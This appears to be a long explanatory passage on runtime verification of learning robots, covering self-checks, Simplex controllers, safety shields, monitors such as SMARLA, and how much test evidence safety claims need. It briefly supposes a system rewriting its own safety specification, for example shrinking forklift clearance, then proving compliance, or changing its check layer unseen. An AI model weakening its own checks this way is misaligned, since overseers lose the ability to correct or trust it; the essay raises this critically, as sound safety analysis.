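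Other researchers apply prediction error to the task itself. In *To Err is Robotic* (2024), a robot uses its value function to detect that a strategy is failing. Suppose it sees something that looks like a handle and estimates the value of its situation at 0.8. It reaches out, grasps nothing, and lowers its estimate to 0.3. The drop suggests that 0.8 was too high for this strategy, so the robot backs off and tries another. The method depends on the second estimate being right. *To Err is Robotic* justifies this by assuming that the failed state resembles the training data more than the deceptive one did. An object that looks securely held but is about to slip would break that assumption.

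The timing of the drop in value also matters, because a robot that detects its mistake only after the parcel has hit the floor is correct but too late to prevent the fall. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for such value functions, includes a test that compares the moment of the steepest drop with the moment an annotated error began. A model that shows no drop gets the worst possible score.

### Checking how much the system has learned

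A robot's individual predictions may be good in the corridors it uses most even though it knows the rest of the building poorly. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define three properties that a program can check during learning to determine whether a system has learned enough. A separate monitor checks them without interfering with the system's actions. It assesses only the learner's knowledge, using the learner's own policy and experience, so a learner could run the same calculation itself.

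The example is a fictional police department that sends a patrol car to the docks, the slums or the bus station in each of six hourly shifts. Each state combines a shift with the car's location, so there are 18 states and, with three actions, 54 state–action pairs. The reward ranges from 0, when the patrol sees no crime, to 3, when it sees a very severe one.

Quality of learning is the first property. The monitor reads the system's current policy and its record of past steps, each of which consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. From these it estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next state and what reward it brings, and it uses the estimates to calculate the value of every state under the policy. It then calculates two measures of how far those values might be off because of limited data. The bias is the expected error in one direction, and the standard deviation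 is the expected scatter. After dividing both by the estimated value, the monitor requires, for every state,

relative bias < 0.05 and relative standard deviation < 0.02.

Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho chose these thresholds only for illustration. (Their explanatory sentence swaps the two numbers, but the formula always has them in this order.) The monitor reports "unverified" until the system has tried every action in every state at least once, because the calculation is impossible before then. It then reports "violated" until both measures are small enough, and "satisfied" after that. In a simulation where the true values were known, the actual error at that point was smaller than the estimated bias.

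The second property is how close the current policy is to the optimal one. The monitor divides the value of the current policy by the value of the best policy it can find, and calculates a range for this ratio in each state. Suppose the current policy has an estimated value of 6 in some state, with a bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting the bias and allowing two standard deviations either way gives a range from 5.7 to 6.1. If the same calculation gives a range from 7.5 to 8.1 for the best policy, the ratio lies between 5.7/8.1, or 70 per cent, and 6.1/7.5, or 81 per cent. In this example, the lower figure must be at least 50 per cent and the upper one at least 70 per cent, so the policy passes.

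The monitor also has to estimate the best policy from the data. If it used the same records to choose that policy and to evaluate it, it would favour actions that happened to turn out well and overestimate their value. It therefore chooses the policy using a random 5 per cent of the records and evaluates it on the other 95 per cent. This removes the overestimate, but 5 per cent of the records may be too few to find the true optimum, in which case the current policy looks closer to optimal than it is.

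The third property is time to learn, the number of steps the system needs to get its value estimates right again after the reward or the policy changes. In one standard learning method, each full round of updates multiplies the remaining correction by at most 1 − α(1 − γ), where α is the learning rate and γ discounts later rewards. With α at 0.75 and γ at 0.5, that factor is 0.625. Because rewards are at most 3, the first correction is at most 6, and shrinking it to 0.05 takes about 10.2 rounds. If the patrol follows a fixed schedule and meets each of its six situations once a night, that comes to 62 steps, as Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho report. In their simulation, the estimates settled after about 30 steps.

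The estimate was cautious in this case, but it is not a strict limit, because it treats a number of separate visits to each state as equivalent to the same number of full rounds. It also depends on the environment staying the same. If the environment changes, the monitor can produce only a very conservative worst-case estimate until it relearns how actions lead to new states.

The most troubling condition for the warehouse robot is that it must have tried every action in every state. That includes "go" when a forklift is at distance 0, 1 or 2, so the robot could complete the check only by breaking the safety rule. Engineers could exclude those actions, but they would have to choose them in advance, which would be a rule from outside the system. The robot could safely try every action in a simulator, where collisions do no harm, but the check would then measure how well it has learned the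 simulator rather than the real warehouse.

A long record can also hide a recent change. After 10,000 crossings of two steps and 100 recent ones of three, the average is still only 2.01. A monitor that weights every record equally would still report satisfactory learning, while a measure of surprise would have risen within a few crossings. The two kinds of check are therefore more useful together. Neither yet applies in this form to every modern system. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho's approach does not cover deep reinforcement learning, where states and actions are usually continuous and nobody can list every state-action pair.

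### Testing a new policy before adopting it

A learner that has found a seemingly better policy can test it before switching. In *Science* in 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues presented algorithms that do this as part of learning. Each algorithm uses some of its data to choose a candidate and tests the candidate on data it has held back. If the test does not show with enough confidence that the candidate keeps undesirable behaviour within a set limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found". People choose both the limit and the required confidence.

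The robot must hold back some data to test the policy it chooses. Suppose it compares 100 candidate policies in 100 crossings each, and every policy makes a forklift brake in 5 per cent of crossings. There is a 98 per cent chance that at least one policy will show at most one failure. The robot would pick that policy and conclude that it fails at most 1 per cent of the time, but in fresh trials the policy would still fail at the same 5 per cent rate as the others.

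Hoeffding's inequality turns the result of the fresh trials into an upper limit. If a policy fails in a share p̂ of n independent trials, then with a confidence of 1 − δ its true failure rate is at most

p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose the candidate fails in 10 of 1,000 trials and people want 95 per cent confidence, so δ is 0.05. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and the square root of 3.0/2,000 is about 0.039, so the limit is 1 + 3.9 = 4.9 per cent. The candidate just passes if the rule allows 5 per cent, but if the rule allows only 2 per cent, the algorithm returns "no solution found", even though the observed rate was 1 per cent. At that observed rate, the candidate would need about 15,000 trials to pass the 2 per cent rule.

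That demand is partly due to the inequality, which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 and so gives a loose limit when failures are rare. An exact calculation for trials that either pass or fail puts the upper limit at about 1.7 per cent, so the same 1,000 trials would satisfy the 2 per cent rule.

The robot should not run an untested policy among real forklifts to get these trials. It could use a simulator or a closed aisle, or it could reuse records of its old policy, giving more weight to the choices that the new policy would make more often. Suppose that in some situation the old policy chose to go one time in ten and the new one always goes. Each recorded "go" then counts ten times, and Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 records grows tenfold, from 3.9 to 39 percentage points, so old data are of little help in judging a policy that behaves very differently.

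Continual learning makes verification harder because the robot must test repeatedly. A 95 per cent test has up to a one-in-twenty chance of passing a policy that breaks the limit. If the robot tests 20 bad candidates on independent data, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64 per cent. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, the robot could allow each test only a 0.25 per cent risk, but then the upper bound for the candidate above rises from 4.9 to 6.5 per cent and the candidate fails the 5 per cent rule. The robot also needs new data for each test, because data that influenced its choice of candidate are no longer held out.

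Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a related approach called safe policy improvement. The learner keeps every environment model that is still plausible given its data, and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. For example, the robot's data might be consistent with crossings that take either two steps or three. Its current policy enters the aisle when the nearest forklift is at distance 4, which is safe in both cases. Entering at distance 3 would save time if crossings take two steps but could cause a collision if they take three, so the robot keeps the old policy until it has ruled out three-step crossings.

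This guarantee only compares the new policy with the old one, so the new policy can keep the old one's faults. If the old policy makes drivers brake in one crossing out of ten, a new policy that does the same is no worse and meets the guarantee. Delgrange adds that existing methods of this kind need extensive data and do not scale to general state spaces. People usually make this complaint about rules checked in advance, but it also applies to at least one form of self-verification.

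### Agents that check rules about their own behaviour

The checks described so far produce numbers. A system can also check what it actually does against explicit rules, much like those a prover uses. Costantini (2012), in *Self-checking Logical Agents*, develops this idea for agents whose programs consist of logical rules. She argues that the order of outside events is unforeseeable and that there are often too many combinations to examine beforehand. If the agent learns new behaviour, even the list of possible events may be incomplete. She therefore wants self-checking to complement checks before deployment.

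Her agents have two layers. The object layer contains the rules by which the agent acts, and the check layer contains statements about how its behaviour should unfold over time. These statements use operators such as "always between times m and n", "at some point between m and n" and "never after m". In one of her examples, the agent must deliver the product within k days of each order's arrival. The agent keeps a time-stamped history of events and its own actions, and checks this history against the statements.

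A statement about an interval can hold only provisionally until the interval ends. If a robot has to stay below a certain speed from step 100 to step 300, then at step 200 it can report only that it has complied so far, and the verdict becomes final at step 300. A rule such as "never after step 100" has no end, so the robot can discover that it has broken the rule but can never conclude that it has kept it.

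Checking takes time, so the agent checks each statement at its own frequency. Costantini points out that an agent should check the temperature of a critical appliance much more often than that of a house. If the frequency is too low, the agent can miss violations. For example, if the warehouse robot checks its distance from forklifts every fifth time step, it can start and finish a two-step crossing between checks, and the record of its checks will show no violation.

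When people find a violation before deployment, they correct the program. At runtime there is usually nobody to do this, so Costantini proposes that the agent repair itself by changing its goals and commitments or adding and removing rules in its program. She and her colleagues have a prototype in DALI, a logic programming language for agents that they developed.

Self-repair suits progress properties better than safety properties. A robot that notices at step 150 that it is unlikely to deliver by step 200 can still choose a shorter route, but a robot that notices a collision can only avoid the next one. For safety, the check layer needs statements that become false before a collision, such as a rule against starting to cross when a forklift is at distance 3 and the last crossing took three steps. Somebody has to think of those statements, and people who write rules before deployment face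 the same difficulty.

The agent's history has a more basic limit. Costantini notes that an agent can describe the world only in terms of what it perceives. If the sensors miss a forklift, the agent's history contains no forklift and its check layer finds no violation. An outside prover and the agent both have to assume that the sensors work. Engineers can test that assumption with a second sensor, but an agent without one can't. The statements are short and readable, though, so people can inspect and dispute them, which they can't do with a sitting test or a table of learning rates. That advantage is lost if the agent changes the check layer without telling people what it changed.

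### Making the verifier part of the learner

Delgrange wants to combine the formal rules of pre-deployment verification with the continual checking of the methods above. He objects to "train-then-verify", in which developers train a policy and then check whether it complies. He calls this conceptually unsatisfactory, and brittle when the environment and the goals keep changing or when many agents act together. If the policy has to adapt after the check, the result no longer applies to it.

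Delgrange's running example is also a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. People give it a specification such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", and software turns this into a reward, so the robot learns from the same statement that the verifier checks. Learning from ordinary temporal logic is intractable in general, but he cites work showing that a discounted logic, in which later events count for less, keeps much of ordinary temporal logic's expressive power and can be learned from a limited amount of data.

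While the robot learns to act, it also learns a world model, a simplified version of its environment that a model checker can analyse. The checker tests whether the policy satisfies the specification in that model and returns the results to the learner. If traffic in the warehouse changes and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier can reject a risky update, send the robot to gather data where the model is weak, or have it refine the model. The verifier should be able to issue a certificate at any time stating whether the policy meets the specification in the model and how closely the model matches the real warehouse.

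The second part is the more important addition. Delgrange imagines a robot that has trained in the main corridor and finds a rarely used shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A proof within the model would wrongly conclude the same. A verifier that also tracked how much data supported each part of the model would mark the shortcut as uncertified, and the robot would stay out or explore it carefully.

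He adds a large language model to handle situations nobody foresaw. It proposes specifications or smaller tasks, based on human instructions or the robot's first observations, and writes a small program that describes how the new surroundings seem to work. A model checker looks for violations and inconsistencies, and the language model revises its program. The robot then acts on the result, gathers new experience and repeats the process. If a corridor is blocked, for example, the language model rewrites the affected part of the specification and submits a new program for verification.

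That step deserves more suspicion than Delgrange gives it. Replacing "use corridor A" with "use corridor B" is harmless. But a system allowed to revise its specification when conditions make it hard to satisfy could also change "keep three cells from forklifts" to "keep two cells from forklifts", and then correctly prove that it complies. People could reserve the safety rules for themselves and leave only routes and subtasks to the language model, but the proposal does not require this. Delgrange presents it as an advantage that the verifier would be "no longer an external auditor". However, the learner and the verifier could then share a mistaken world model, and there are also logical limits on what any system can prove about itself.

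Researchers have learned world models with a measurable error and have proved versions of safe policy improvement for deep learning, but nobody has combined these parts into the whole loop. Delgrange's paper, which appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, offers an agenda and a warehouse story but no experiment. He lists several obstacles. Methods that verify during learning either need an accurate model of the safety-relevant surroundings, need fully known dynamics, or fail to scale. Estimates of a world model's error are conservative and often assume that the data do not change. The theorems on safe policy improvement for deep learning have not yet produced a practical algorithm that plans with the world model. In the language-model loop, the generated programs may be inconsistent, verification may be too slow for repeated revision, and small errors in the specification may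 grow from one round to the next.

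## The case for an outside monitor that runs beside the system

Supporters of an outside monitor want a checker that works on live data and is independent of the learner. A verifier inside the learner, as Delgrange proposes, works on live data but may share the learner's mistakes. A proof written before release avoids that risk but can't account for anything that happens later.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) base their argument on safety-critical engineering, where engineers typically have to show that a system fails less than once in a billion uses. Testing alone can't show that, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Because nobody understands a large neural network that well, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and guarding it with simpler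 components that engineers can verify in the usual way.

A proof about such a guard remains valid when the learner's policy changes, because the policy isn't part of the proof. Even a proof that takes a long time to produce may be worth the effort if the guard stays the same for years.

### From observing to intervening

A runtime monitor compares a specification with a trace, the record of its observations so far, and returns a verdict. For example, a rule might say that no forklift moves more than one cell per time step. If a forklift's distance reads 9, 8, 7 and then 5, the verdict becomes "violated" at the fourth reading.

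Runtime enforcement goes further and changes what the system does. Enforcement methods for ordinary software usually judge only the trace and step in when the next event would break the rule. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, warn that this may be too late for a learning system. When the robot is halfway across the aisle and a forklift is at distance 1, the trace contains no collision, but the forklift can now cause one whatever the robot does. An enforcer therefore needs an environment model, as a prover does, to work out what the surroundings could do next.

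### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, summarizes it as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A simple controller that engineers have verified can take over, and a decision module, also verified, switches between them.

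*Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. The main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Engineers define a safe region, which excludes collisions and other unsafe outcomes. The recovery region is the smaller set of states within it from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. Suppose the warehouse robot drives towards a wall at its top speed of 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop. If it is still at top speed 1.5 metres from the wall, it is in the safe region but has left the recovery region, and it will hit the wall even if it brakes.

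The decision module also has to allow for the time between its checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique, shrinking the recovery region by the furthest the state can move in one time step. If the module checks every half second, the robot can travel another metre between checks, so the simple controller must take over once the gap falls below 3 metres.

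In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module also returns control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable. Otherwise, a single alarm would leave the robot on its slower controller even after the danger had passed.

This arrangement still requires verification, but of different components. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that accepts heavy verification of the simple controller, the monitor and the switching logic in exchange for using a complex controller that nobody can certify. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the proof does not apply if the computer running the decision module freezes.

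Engineers may be able to relax the demand for an advance proof of the backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks at runtime, so the backup can be a neural network too. In a case study on groups of F-16 aircraft, the architecture provably prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

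### How a shield filters actions

Simplex replaces one controller with another, whereas a shield blocks individual actions and leaves the rest to the learner. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how a program can compute a shield by treating the problem as a game in which the environment tries to cause an accident. The program starts with a list of unsafe states. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into a state already on the list, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The agent can avoid the unsafe states indefinitely from any state that remains.

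Of the 60 states in the warehouse model, two are collisions. The first pass adds one more unsafe state, with the robot one step in and the forklift at distance 1. The second pass adds none, because the robot could only enter these states from the edge, where it can wait instead. That leaves 57 safe states. The shield blocks any action that might lead out of them, so it blocks "go" at distances 0, 1 and 2. The program computes this entry distance of 3 without using the robot's policy.

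Engineers can attach a shield before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. This is easier to add to an existing system but can confuse learning. For example, if the shield replaces "go" with "wait" and the agent credits the resulting reward to "go", it learns the wrong value for "go". The learning algorithm should credit the reward to "wait", the action the agent took.

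Shields work during training as well as after it, so a robot can learn by trial and error without making fatal errors. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a simulated drone that delivers packages on a grid while a second drone may try to ram it. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually earned about as much reward, but collided many times first.

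In another demonstration, wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. The only useful route without risk was a long detour round a building. The shield therefore blocked an action only if the lowest achievable risk of a crash over the next 20 steps exceeded a threshold. Agents with thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent learned faster and earned more reward than an unshielded agent or one with a threshold of zero.

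These thresholds apply to each decision separately, but the risks accumulate. An agent that takes a 3 per cent risk ten times has a 26 per cent chance of at least one crash, even though the shield allowed every step. Shields also do little to ensure progress properties. The warehouse shield, for example, would let the robot wait forever.

Both demonstrations were small, and the shields had correct models of them. But Könighofer and colleagues report that another group computed shields for 43 safety properties in 31 Atari games, and recent methods can handle billions of states. If the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, though, the shield will let the agent enter it.

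### Shields that adapt

If the warehouse brings in forklifts that move two cells per step, the shield will go on approving crossings at distance 3. Engineers could compute a new shield, but the delay could be fatal, as Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. They instead compute a shield in advance for a whole family of specifications and adapt it as the true one becomes known. They tested this on a robot that discovers obstacles as it explores. Engineers could do the same in the warehouse for changes they anticipate, preparing entry distances of 3, 5, 7 and 9 for forklifts that move up to one, two, three or four cells per step.

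Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, a group that includes Platzer, write the unknown quantities into the proof itself. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The engineers prove safety for any lower bound θ_min and upper bound φ_max, and the shield tightens these bounds as measurements come in. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can rely on a braking rate of at least

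θ_min · B − φ_max.

Suppose B is 1 metre per second squared and the train travels at 20 metres per second. With cautious initial bounds of 0.6 and 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 and the train needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements later justify bounds of 0.9 and 0.05, the rate rises to 0.85 and the distance falls to 235 metres. The shield starts out strict and becomes more permissive, and the proof has to show that better knowledge never makes a safe state unsafe.

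However, θ and φ are constants in this example. If ice formed on the rails, the true value of θ might fall below the bound, and because the method replaces a bound only with a tighter one, the shield would keep using a bound that overstates the braking. Feng and colleagues do handle one kind of variation, a slope that changes along the track. Each measurement gives a bound that loosens as the train moves away from where it was taken. The rate of loosening depends on how quickly the slope can change, which the engineers must know beforehand.

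Some methods called adaptive only learn more about an environment that stays the same, which is easier than keeping up with one that changes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield and the policy together as the agent learns how likely each outcome is. It assumes that the environment is static and that the agent already knows every state and which transitions are possible.

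*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) is one of two other methods that aim to handle real change. It infers hidden features of how the system moves and blocks actions based on how uncertain its predictions are. In simulations that differed from the training conditions, it consistently reduced safety violations, which is weaker than preventing them. It also needs a dataset gathered in advance, so the complaint about extensive data can apply to an outside monitor too.

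*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that writes assumptions about the environment into the specification, detects when events contradict one, repairs the specification automatically and computes a new shield. It tests the method on a mine-pump control problem and the Atari game Seaquest. Anyone using this in a warehouse would want to ensure that the software could change the assumption about forklift speeds but not the rule against collisions. The repair also begins only after an assumption has been violated, and by then the robot may already be in the aisle.

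### When the alarm comes too late

Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, tested a monitor of this kind. They first used a model checker to verify a delivery robot on the assumption that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 metres per second. In a simulation, a monitor then checked for faster obstacles, and the robot braked if the monitor detected one. The aim was for the robot to be stationary in any collision.

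The experiments varied the obstacle's speed and the radius within which the robot reacted. The monitor prevented collisions in some conditions that the proof didn't cover. But the robot still hit obstacles that moved too fast, even when the radius was adequate for the assumed speed. When the radius was too small, the robot also hit obstacles that stayed within the assumed speed limit.

In the warehouse example, suppose the entry distance is 3, a new forklift can move two cells per step, and a monitor flags any forklift that does so. If the forklift comes down the aisle while the robot is still at the edge, successive readings of its distance might be 9, 7 and 5. The monitor raises the alarm at the second reading. The robot can then stay where it is, or use the entry distance of 5 that the formula in the warehouse proof gives for faster forklifts.

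Now suppose the forklift is parked at distance 3 when the robot sets off, then starts up and reaches distance 1 in a single step. The monitor raises the alarm immediately, but the robot is halfway across and needs another step to get out either way. The forklift reaches the crossing during that step. The alarm was correct, but it came one time step before the collision, too late for any action to prevent it. If the readings arrived a step late, as they did in Aniculaesei and colleagues' model, the alarm would coincide with the collision.

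| Forklift's distance when the robot enters | After one step at two cells per step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, alarm | Collision |
| 4 | 2, alarm | Collision |
| 5 | 3, alarm | 1, robot is across |

In Simplex terms, the robot left the recovery region when it entered the aisle, but the monitor was using the wrong region. The alarm still protects later crossings. To protect the first crossing, the engineers would have to use an entry distance of 5 from the start and accept more waiting. Watching each forklift longer before entering would be of limited help, because a driver who has been going slowly can speed up.

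### Starting from several verified models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) deals with this delay by giving the system several environment models in advance, each with a proof that certain actions are safe in it. The system discards any model that an observation contradicts, and at every step it may take only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. Discarding a model may therefore make more actions available.

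Engineers can produce these models with verification-preserving model updates. Each update changes a model and its proof together, so that the new proof still establishes safety. One update adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, widens the controller's safety margin to match and edits the proof. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. The updates usually take place before deployment because they need a lot of computation.

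Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never enters an unsafe state if one of the initial models is accurate. They also describe a version that favours actions whose results will distinguish between models, as long as those actions are safe under every model.

They tested the method on simulated cars that follow another car, with an unknown factor that changed the effect of acceleration in each episode. It had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while their earlier method, Justified Speculative Control, which relies on a single model, had 204. The candidates always included the true model, however, so the experiment supports the theorem but doesn't show how often engineers would manage to include that model.

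In the warehouse, the engineers might include one model in which forklifts move at most one cell per step and another in which they move at most two. The robot would then enter only at distance 5 or more, which is safe in both models, and would no longer repeat its mistake with the parked forklift. Seeing a forklift move two cells would rule out the first model, but seeing single-cell moves would not rule out the second, because a forklift that can move two cells can also move one. The robot could therefore never go back to entering at distance 3, however long it watched slow forklifts.

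A forklift that moved three cells would contradict both models, and the theorem would no longer apply. Read literally, the published algorithm would then permit every action, because no models would remain to rule any out. Engineers would need to add an instruction to stop in that case. Feng and colleagues also criticise finite sets of models as a limited way to represent uncertainty. They use bounds on unknown quantities, which are meant to cover many more possibilities.

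### What the monitor can perceive

All these methods need to know where the forklifts are. If the monitor gets this information from a neural network, engineers face the same verification problem in the component meant to solve it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a guard assured only if it does not depend on machine learning for perception or action.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian walking with a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and from then on the software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that received the same information would have failed too, even with a perfect proof about braking distances. Engineers now have better ways to combine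 sensor data, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby, nobody knows how to provide assurance for those methods either.

Supporters can reply that a guard often needs to perceive much less than the learner does. An ordinary navigation system can keep an unmanned aircraft inside a permitted block of airspace without recognising anything in it. Designers can also simplify the task, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track instead of a lane in traffic. In the warehouse, a row of light beams across the aisle could measure a forklift's position and speed without any learned perception.

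That reply works less well on public roads. Simple automatic brakes are a partial solution, but tests by the American Automobile Association found current systems completely ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. A guard with its own learned perception would probably add some protection, but how much would depend on whether the guard and the driver failed in the same situations. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to rule this out.

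### Using the agent's own values as a warning

A monitor can also learn the warning signs from the agent, without a model of the environment. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built such a monitor in *SMARLA*. It uses the agent's Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the future reward from each available action. SMARLA divides each Q-value by a number d, rounds up, and groups states whose results match. If d is 0.2, a state that scores 0.53 for "go" and 0.71 for "wait" is grouped with one that scores 0.57 and 0.78, because both become 3 and 4. In a simulated motorway task, this reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups.

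The researchers then ran the agent thousands of times and labelled each run as safe or unsafe. They used these runs to train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict a violation from the groups the agent had visited so far. SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of a confidence interval around the predicted probability reaches 50 per cent. The interval reflects how much the trees' predictions differ, so it can be narrow even when they are all wrong.

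The monitor was tested on 1,000 new runs of each of three tasks. The violations were a cart leaving its permitted range while balancing a pole, a car crossing the wrong border of a valley, and a collision on a motorway.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms (share of safe runs) | Average step of the alarm | Average steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 (1%) | 41 | 104 |
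| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 (0.2%) | 21 | 74 |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | 46 (4.8%) | 4 | 3 |

The first two results are impressive, particularly the long warning times. The motorway result is much weaker, and the motorway task is the one most like the warehouse, since the danger comes from other vehicles. SMARLA missed 19 of the 59 collisions and gave only three steps' warning on average. Because collisions were rare, roughly half of all the alarms were false, even with a false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent.

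SMARLA also depends on the agent's Q-values, although it is described as a "black-box" monitor and doesn't need the agent's weights or training data. If a new kind of forklift doesn't change the robot's Q-values, it won't change SMARLA's prediction either. When SMARLA encounters a group of states that was absent from its training data, it can either stop the agent or ignore the group. Zolfagharian and colleagues ignored such groups because they were rare in the tests, but they could become common if the environment changed, and stopping would then be safer.

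The method currently works only for agents that learn Q-values and choose from a fixed list of actions. It also needs examples of failure. The training data for the motorway task included 222 collisions, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse.

### Overcaution and deadlines

A guard that assumes the worst will often intervene when nothing would have gone wrong. With an entry distance of 5, the robot waits for slow forklifts that it could safely have crossed in front of. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the main system has to take account of the guard. A self-driving car may correctly calculate that a manoeuvre is safe, but if that manoeuvre would trigger the emergency brakes, the car has to choose a worse one.

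Stopping isn't always harmless either. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. A warehouse robot that stops halfway across an aisle, rather than at its edge, becomes an obstacle. Engineers can reduce unnecessary interventions by allowing a small risk, as in the drone example, or by relaxing the shield as measurements accumulate. Both methods give up some of the cautious version's protection because they depend on the model or the measurements being right.

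The guard must also decide in time. Könighofer and colleagues note that an enforcer can't halt the environment while it analyses an action. Computing all the answers in advance avoids the delay, but in a large environment this takes a long time and produces enormous tables, and it is impossible if part of the environment is unknown. Könighofer and other co-authors instead analysed the next few steps while the agent was between decisions. That method has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits only agents that can safely pause. The warehouse robot can pause at the edge of the aisle but not halfway across, so a slow check has to finish before the robot enters.

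## How much evidence is needed, and how long it stays valid

A robot whose safety check is slow can wait at the edge of the aisle until the check finishes. Slow evidence gathering is a harder problem, because the warehouse may change before the engineers have enough evidence. Critics of pre-deployment verification say that it needs extensive data and that its results stop being valid when the surroundings change. How justified each complaint is depends on whether the evidence comes from trials, a proof or the robot's own checks.

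### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the warehouse managers accept at most one collision in 10,000 crossings, and the engineers have no proof and can only run trials. If each crossing ends in a collision with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n crossings without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers need n to be large enough that a robot with a collision rate of p or more would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

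(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a limit of one collision in 10,000 crossings, the robot needs about 30,000 crossings without a collision, which take 300 days at 100 a day.

The minimum of 30,000 crossings is enough only if the robot has no collisions during the trial. One collision raises the requirement to about 47,400 crossings, and two raise it to about 63,000. These figures also assume that the engineers leave the policy alone after a collision. If they repair it, they have a new policy and must start counting again. A good robot can also fail the trial. One that averages one collision in 100,000 crossings has a tenth of the collision rate the managers allow, but it still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one collision in 30,000.

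The amount of data needed depends on how rare the failure has to be. If the managers only wanted to limit blocked crossings to one in 100, three days of trials would be enough. It also depends on how quickly trials accumulate before the policy changes. Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion system, replaces its policy about every two hours and handles roughly 30 million requests in that time. If failures could be detected and none occurred, this would show that the failure rate was below about one in 10 million. A warehouse robot that learned every night would make only 100 crossings with each policy, so a day without collisions would show only that its collision rate was below 3 per cent.

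### The record on public roads

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied the rule to self-driving cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock expected some failures, so they also calculated how far the cars would have to drive if failures occurred.

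| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| a rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers cannot establish safety against deaths and injuries by test-driving before release.

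Ten years later, one fleet has almost reached 275 million miles, the smallest figure for deaths. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the cars drove 50 million of those miles from April through June. At that pace, they would have passed 275 million in early July.

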